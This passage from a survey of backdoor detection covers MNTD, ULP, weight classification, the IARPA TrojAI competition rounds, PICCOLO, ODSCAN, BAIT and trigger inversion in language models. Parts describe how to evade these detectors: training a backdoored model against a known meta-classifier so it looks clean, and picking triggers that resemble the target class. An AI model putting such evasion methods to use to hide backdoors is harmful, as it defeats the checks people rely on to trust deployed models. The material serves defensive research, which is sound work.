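An attacker who has a copy of the meta-classifier and its queries can defeat MNTD by adding the meta-classifier's score to the training loss, so the network learns both the backdoor and how to look clean. In Xu and colleagues' tests, this always worked and barely reduced accuracy or attack success.

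To resist attackers who know the detection procedure, MNTD-robust gives the meta-classifier random weights and never trains them. It tunes only the queries, adjusting them until the meta-classifier separates clean shadow models from backdoored ones. The defender can draw new weights for each inspection and reuse the shadow models. Because the attacker doesn't know the weights, they can only practise against a different random meta-classifier.

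Under this attack, the ROC-AUC ranged from 0.756 for blended triggers on CIFAR-10 to 0.973 for local triggers on electricity data, and averaged 0.89. Without an attack, the randomised version scored between 0.844 and 1.000. The attacker in this test practised against one random meta-classifier, and practising against many at once might work better.

### The cost of shadow models

On digits, MNTD took 2.6 milliseconds to scan a model and Neural Cleanse took 57 seconds. But MNTD first needed about 14 hours to train its 4,096 shadow models, at 12 seconds each. At those speeds, MNTD saves time only if a defender checks more than about 860 models for the same task. Digit classifiers are also tiny, and if each shadow model took a day to train, one machine would need more than 11 years to train the full set. Xu and colleagues got good results with 256 shadow models, though accuracy continued to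 rise as they added more.

This suits a marketplace that screens many similar models, but not the developer Popovic and colleagues describe, who receives a single model and has neither clean and backdoored examples nor the means to train them.

The shadow models must also resemble the model under test, and the detector ULP illustrates what can happen when they don't. Much like MNTD, it feeds a few tuned patterns to a network and classifies the network by its outputs. Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2019) reported in *Universal Litmus Patterns* that this worked on thousands of networks trained on four image datasets.

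Shen and colleagues, who developed K-Arm, trained ULP on 500 models from the first TrojAI round and submitted it to the program's test server. ULP took 0.1 seconds per model, compared with 290 for K-Arm, but its ROC-AUC was 0.59, compared with 0.91 for K-Arm. Its cross-entropy loss, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, was 1.18, worse than the 0.69 a detector would have scored by giving every model a 50% chance of being backdoored.

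Shen and colleagues suspected two causes. ULP's original experiments used fixed classes, but the classes in TrojAI changed from model to model, so the same output could mean different things. The TrojAI triggers also had little in common, so the classifier seemed to overfit, learning details of its 500 training models that did not carry over to new ones. Shen and colleagues did not run ULP in later rounds because it could not handle the variety of network designs.

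### Weight analysis

A classifier can also examine a model's parameters directly, without running the model on any input. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the TrojAI program's final report, describe several such methods. One of the simplest is linear weight classification, which works as follows:

1. Take a set of models already labelled clean or backdoored. If they all started from the same pretrained network, subtract its weights, which leaves only the changes made by later training.
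2. Rescale each tensor (a block of weights, such as one layer's connections) so that blocks with large values do not dominate.
3. Train a small classifier on each tensor separately and keep the 25 tensors that best separate clean from backdoored models.
4. Within those tensors, test every weight by itself and keep the 1,000 whose ROC-AUC is furthest from 0.5.
5. Fit a logistic regression to these weights. It multiplies each weight by a learned coefficient, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the model is backdoored.

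The table gives its ROC-AUC in six TrojAI rounds.

| Round | Task | Labelled models | Linear weight classification | Best other result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image recognition | 288 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 13 | Object detection | 121 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 238 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 120 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 222 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

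The failure in round 13 is hard to explain. The method did well on object detection in round 10, and round 15 had just as few labelled models and as many network designs.

The method has more difficulty with models trained from random starting weights. The neurons in a layer have no fixed order, so swapping two of them, along with their connections, moves the weights to different places in the list without changing the network's behaviour. Weight number 500 may therefore play a different role in every model. One remedy is to sort the values in each tensor, which removes the effect of the order but also discards each weight's position. On models from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, sorting raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for digit classifiers and from 0.44 to 0.90 for traffic sign classifiers.

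Some weight tests can work without labelled models. In the last layer of a classifier, each label has its own row of weights. The target label of a universal backdoor has to accept features from every class, so its row tends to accumulate unusually large positive weights. A team at the University of California, San Diego, added up each row and checked the sums for a single outlier with a standard statistical test. Labelled models still help the defender set a threshold, because normal variation differs between model designs.

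Model size is a more general problem. A small network uses most of its weights for its ordinary task, so a backdoor has to change some of them noticeably, whereas a large network has enough spare capacity for a backdoor to consist of many tiny changes. Reese and colleagues show that detection accuracy falls as models grow, with the dataset and trigger type held fixed. They advise caution about this trend, partly because larger models also give the classifier more features to learn from, which means it needs more examples. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024), which introduced the linear method, also warns that backdoors may be fundamentally hard to find in models with far more capacity than their task needs. The TrojAI report concludes that weight analysis works best on smaller models when the defender has a reference set of labelled examples, and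 that it degrades significantly on large, complex ones.

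## TrojAI, the competitions and Neural Cleanse as a baseline

In most of the comparisons so far, developers tested their own detector against others. TrojAI was a more independent test because a government laboratory ran every team's detector on the same hidden models. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, announced the program in February 2019. According to IARPA's *TrojAI* page, it invited proposals that May, the same month Wang and colleagues presented Neural Cleanse.

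Work on TrojAI began in 2020. In 2022, IARPA extended the program to more kinds of models and to removing backdoors. By the end, the test teams had trained 19,264 models for the rounds, about half of them backdoored. The models ranged in size from networks with a few layers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

### How a round worked

Each round covered one task, such as classifying traffic signs or answering questions about a text. The organisers trained clean and backdoored models for the task and published some with labels so teams could develop detectors. They kept the rest hidden. The first round, in June 2020, had 1,000 published models, 100 hidden test models and another 100 in reserve.

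Each team packaged its detector as a software container. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran it on test models that the teams did not receive, then posted the score on a public leaderboard (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020, *Trojan Detection Evaluation*). The detector had no internet access and a limited running time, set at 10 minutes per model in the first object detection round. Teams outside the program could also enter.

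The organisers tried to ensure that detectors were finding backdoors and not just badly trained models. They required high accuracy on clean data and triggers that worked reliably. For label-specific backdoors, they often also put the trigger on images from other classes but kept the correct labels, which trained the network to react to the trigger only on the victim class.

The main score was originally cross-entropy. A detector gives each model a probability p of being backdoored. The penalty is −ln(p) if the model is backdoored and −ln(1 − p) if it is clean, and the score is the average penalty. For a clean model, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.999 are both wrong, but the penalty is 2.3 for the first and 6.9 for the second. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities and learned to avoid extreme values.

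The program later made ROC-AUC the main score, because it depends only on how a detector ranks the models. In the August 2020 image round, a detector from Indiana University had a ROC-AUC of 0.71, which is better than guessing, but its cross-entropy was 6.19, far worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by answering 0.5 for every model.

### The trigger inversion results

Reese and colleagues list results for trigger inversion in 17 rounds. The table gives the ROC-AUC for teams from Purdue University, the research institute SRI International and Indiana University. A dash means they list no result.

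| Round | Task | Purdue | SRI | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classification | 0.91 | – | – |
| August 2020 | Image classification | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| December 2020 | Image classification | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| February 2021 | Image classification | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| March 2021 | Sentiment of reviews | 0.94 | – | 0.95 |
| April 2021 | Sentiment of reviews | 0.94 | – | 0.79 |
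| May 2021 | Finding names in text | 0.92 | – | 0.83 |
| September 2021 | Question answering | 0.92 | – | 0.84 |
| January 2022 | Mixed language tasks | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| August 2022 | Object detection | 0.96 | – | – |
| September 2022 | Image classification | – | 0.86 | – |
| February 2023 | Object detection | 0.93 | – | – |
| July 2023 | Reinforcement learning | – | 1.00 | – |
| August 2023 | Reinforcement learning | – | 1.00 | – |
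| November 2023 | Android malware | – | 0.99 | – |
| February 2024 | Botnet traffic | – | 0.71 | – |
| April 2024 | Language models | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |

Purdue, whose researchers also worked on K-Arm, scored between 0.90 and 0.92 in the 2020 and 2021 image rounds. Indiana's scores fell as low as 0.61 in the same rounds, so trigger inversion did not guarantee a good result.

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, but some of the highest scores in the table came from methods that do not search for a trigger. SRI's reinforcement learning detector measures how sensitive an agent's decisions are to small changes in its observations, and passes the measurements to a classifier trained on clean and backdoored agents. This makes the detector closer to MNTD than to Neural Cleanse. In the April 2024 round, Purdue's detector looked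 for the attacker's target text, and SRI's looked for passages that the model seemed to have memorised.

### PICCOLO and the search for words

Neural Cleanse adjusts pixels a little at a time, following the gradient of the loss. This does not work directly on text, because a word such as "seriously" cannot be changed by a small amount. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) count about 30,000 possible tokens for each position in a trigger, so a three-token trigger has about 27 trillion possibilities, too many to try them all.

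The Purdue team's PICCOLO represents the unknown trigger word as a set of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary. It also uses matrix multiplications to convert words into tokens, so that gradients can pass through this step. The optimizer can then gradually raise the probability of words that push the model towards the target label.

The result is a set of likely trigger words, which may not work as a trigger when combined. PICCOLO therefore checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any one of them. It reached a ROC-AUC of about 0.9 in tests on 3,839 models and came first in two TrojAI rounds.

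The same group's DBS also searches over mixtures of tokens, but gradually forces each mixture towards a single token. Doing so too early can leave the search stuck on a token that doesn't activate the backdoor.

### ODSCAN and object detection

An object detector draws boxes around the things in an image and labels each one. A trigger might relabel, move or delete a box. For example, a patch on one zebra might make the model miss that zebra but still find the rest of the herd. A search for a trigger that changes labels has to consider every victim object, target class and box. Existing scanners such as ABS and Neural Cleanse averaged about 50 hours per model, 300 times the limit of 10 minutes.

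ODSCAN, also from Purdue, first uses clean images to choose a few likely pairs of victim and target classes. For each pair, it optimizes a patch against all the boxes for a few steps, then concentrates on the boxes where confidence in the target class has risen most. It restricts the patch to a polygon, because a trigger on a physical object is likely to be a compact shape. A scan takes a few hundred seconds.

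ODSCAN was 94% accurate on 594 models from two TrojAI rounds, while six image scanners that the team had adapted to the task averaged 61%. ODSCAN had two advantages in this comparison, since it was faster and was designed for object detectors.

### BAIT and the attacker's target text

A backdoored language model can produce a whole sentence chosen by the attacker. One of the Purdue team's test models answered "Michael! He is the best!" when the prompt contained the trigger. BAIT searches for the attacker's target text instead of the trigger.

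It relies on the fact that language models predict each token from the ones before it. Training on the backdoor also teaches the model that the words of the target follow one another. If a defender starts the answer to an ordinary prompt with "Michael", the model becomes unusually likely to continue with the rest of the target, even without the trigger.

BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of the output and averages the probabilities of possible continuations over a set of ordinary prompts. It keeps several candidates at each step because averages from a few prompts are unreliable. If one continuation remains highly probable throughout, BAIT flags the model.

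The team tested BAIT on 125 models: 12 from TrojAI, 110 it had trained itself, and three closed OpenAI models it had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service. BAIT's average ROC-AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five adapted text-search methods.

### What the perfect score in 2024 covered

Reese and colleagues also write that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". The two perfect scores in April 2024 are weak evidence against this, because they came from a small test on a kind of backdoor favourable to detection.

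The round had only 12 training models and 12 test models. If six of the test models were clean, a detector that wrongly flags 10% of clean models would still have a 53% chance of flagging none of the six.

The triggers and responses were also fixed pieces of text, which the models had learned almost word for word. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", and a model given only "mercury" would complete the phrase. The organisers concluded that this made the backdoors very easy to detect. They had also excluded any backdoored model in which a trigger worked 95% of the time or less.

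Program researchers ran the four detectors that had earned perfect scores on 12 models whose triggers were less reliable. The results varied widely, and the worst were roughly as good as guessing. In a similar test on question-answering models, however, the median fall in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05.

The organisers later trained language models to answer a question correctly and then advertise an invented product. The advertisement's wording changed with the question, so BAIT has no fixed sentence to find. An attacker could also use an abstract idea or the context of a conversation as the trigger. The warning about infeasibility refers to subtle triggers like these, which the April 2024 test did not include.

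### Trigger inversion in language models since 2025

Li and colleagues worked on a different problem, that many ordinary words behave like triggers. Adding "magnificent" to a bad review, for example, may make a model classify it as positive even if the model has no backdoor. A search for words that produce a positive label will find many such words before it finds the attacker's phrase.

Their 2025 method, BABI, ranks single tokens, keeps the best 20 and extends them one token at a time. It penalises candidates whose internal representation resembles that of clean examples from the target class. The team tested it on ten copies of FLAN-T5-small, a language model with about 80 million parameters. Five had a backdoor triggered by the phrase "Tell me seriously." The scores separated the five true combinations of model and target label from the other 15. The full trigger phrase ranked first among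 the recovered candidates in one model and second in another.

The same team extended this to models of up to 4 billion parameters. *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) penalises candidates that move a prompt's internal representation towards ordinary examples of the target class. In one backdoored FLAN-T5-small model, the penalty raised the candidate "seriously" from 830th place to second.

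The largest model, Qwen3-4B, sorted questions into seven topics. The team trained ten backdoored models for each combination of trigger and poisoning method. The table shows how many of these each detector caught when the share of poisoned data was high, and how many of ten clean models it wrongly flagged.

| Detector | "Tell me seriously" | "mb" | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSO-LLM, searching over tokens | 9 to 10 | 9 to 10 | 1 |
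| CSO-LLM, searching over continuous values | 8 | 9 to 10 | 2 |
| DBS | 2 to 5 | 3 to 5 | 9 |
| PICCOLO | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 |

The token search also recovered 55 of the 60 tokens in the longer trigger across 20 models. However, it is slow, taking 1,400 minutes (about 23 hours) on a model with 0.6 billion parameters and only two labels. The continuous version, which detects a backdoor without recovering its words, took 20 minutes.

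An attacker can exploit the penalty by choosing a trigger that resembles the target class. CSO-LLM missed all ten models with the trigger "fabulous magnificent". The drawback for the attacker is that other positive words began to activate the backdoor too, with a median success rate of 42%. A filter that removes out-of-place words from prompts also caught both trigger words.

These experiments cover models that choose one answer from a fixed list. Li and colleagues leave unrestricted text generation to future work.

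### Natural trojans

Words like "magnificent" are one example of natural trojans, a problem that TrojAI encountered throughout. A natural trojan is a trigger-like weakness that a model learns from ordinary data. If most cows in the training images stand on grass, a model may learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow.

Program researchers looked for such models by listing the clean ones that at least half of the teams' best detectors flagged as backdoored. In most rounds, these made up between 4% and 14% of the clean models. They had often received stronger adversarial training, which teaches a model to withstand small malicious changes to its input. In one text round, half of them had been trained on the same collection of grocery reviews, although the round used 11 collections. The detectors may have been reacting to real weaknesses or performing poorly on unfamiliar data.

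In another experiment, the researchers searched traffic sign classifiers for small patches that could imitate a planted trigger. After they excluded patches that had rediscovered a real trigger, no small patch on a sign worked more than 80% of the time, while planted triggers almost always worked. The researchers concluded that natural weaknesses did not appear to distort the program's scores. But they ran this experiment on round 11, where only one of 108 clean models had been wrongly flagged by at least half of the detectors, so there were few false alarms to explain.

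The gap can also be much narrower, because a search often recovers an imperfect copy of the trigger. In the object detection rounds, ODSCAN's recovered triggers often worked only 50% to 70% of the time, and patches on clean models could work more than 50% of the time. ODSCAN therefore also uses the model's confidence in each changed box.

Ex-Ray, another Purdue method, checks whether a recovered trigger just reproduces an ordinary difference between two classes. Suppose two people look identical except for their noses. Swapping the noses would make a face recognition model mistake each person for the other. Ex-Ray finds the neurons that encode such differences and compares them with the neurons that the trigger affects. If the two sets largely match, Ex-Ray treats the trigger as natural. Adding this check improved Neural Cleanse's accuracy by 25% and ABS's by 17% to 41%.

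### Transfer and removal

Detectors often performed poorly outside the round their developers had tuned them for. NIST ran detectors from each of three image classification rounds on models from the other two. One team's detector did well in the December 2020 round but poorly on models from the rounds before and after. Purdue's later entries transferred better.

Adapting a detector to a new domain, such as from images to text, took substantial extra work, even when the general idea stayed the same. Detectors were sensitive to how the inspected models were trained, including the learning rate and the number of training passes. An attacker can also train a model to resist gradient-based searches.

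Removing a backdoor proved difficult too. TrojAI measured it with a score called fidelity:

fidelity = (share of attack success removed) × (share of ordinary performance kept)

A repair scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 if it cuts attack success from 100% to 20% and keeps 90% of the model's accuracy. In the October 2024 round on language models, the best entry scored 0.52, and triggers still worked 66% of the time on average after its repairs. Another entry reduced that rate to 41%, but its repaired models scored 25% on a four-choice general knowledge test, no better than guessing. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem because a defender cannot be certain that no trace of the backdoor remains.

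### The competitions

Researchers also tested detectors in open competitions, including the Trojan Detection Challenges of 2022 and 2023. Researchers later tested linear weight classification on models from the 2022 challenge, and the Purdue team used target sentences from the 2023 challenge to build test models for BAIT.

A 2024 competition at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, tested whether people could recognise recovered triggers. The organisers planted 16 backdoors in one image classifier and told entrants about 12 of them. They then showed the recovered images to 100 people, who had to identify each trigger from eight options.

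FEUD, the second-place entry, started with a gradient search much like Neural Cleanse's. It then used one AI model to describe the result in words and another to redraw it as a more natural picture. Random guessing would identify a trigger 12.5% of the time. Among the 12 known triggers, 92% of people recognised a clownfish patch and 82% a smiley face, but only 17% recognised a strawberry. Recognition ranged from 5% to 27% for textures covering the whole image, such as wood grain or elephant skin.

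### How Neural Cleanse became the baseline

Neural Cleanse was one of the first backdoor detectors, and its code is public. It needs little data, and its anomaly index has a fixed threshold, so researchers can run it on a new set of models without first training shadow models or a classifier. The TABOR, ABS, DeepInspect, MNTD and K-Arm papers all used it as a baseline, which gave developers of later detectors a reason to do the same.

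Researchers still use Neural Cleanse in 2026. The tests of CLIP-Inspector included an adapted version. In a paper at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, Li and colleagues report that adding their class-feature penalty to Neural Cleanse and two other detectors substantially improved detection and reduced false alarms.

Neural Cleanse may score poorly as a baseline because of how the researchers configured it, as the conflicting traffic sign results in the TABOR dispute suggest. A comparison would be more convincing if they first reproduced the original results and then moved to new models. A detector that finishes within the time limit has a practical advantage over one that doesn't, but the result doesn't show which would be more accurate if both could finish. On text or whole-image triggers, a win over Neural Cleanse may only show that the new detector can handle a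 case Neural Cleanse was never intended for.

Newer baselines have the same problem. PICCOLO won two TrojAI rounds, but it caught almost none of the backdoored Qwen3-4B models when Li and colleagues ran it. Those models differed from the ones in the TrojAI rounds, and a competing team had chosen PICCOLO's settings. TrojAI reduced the risk of poorly chosen settings by having each team tune its own detector before NIST ran it.
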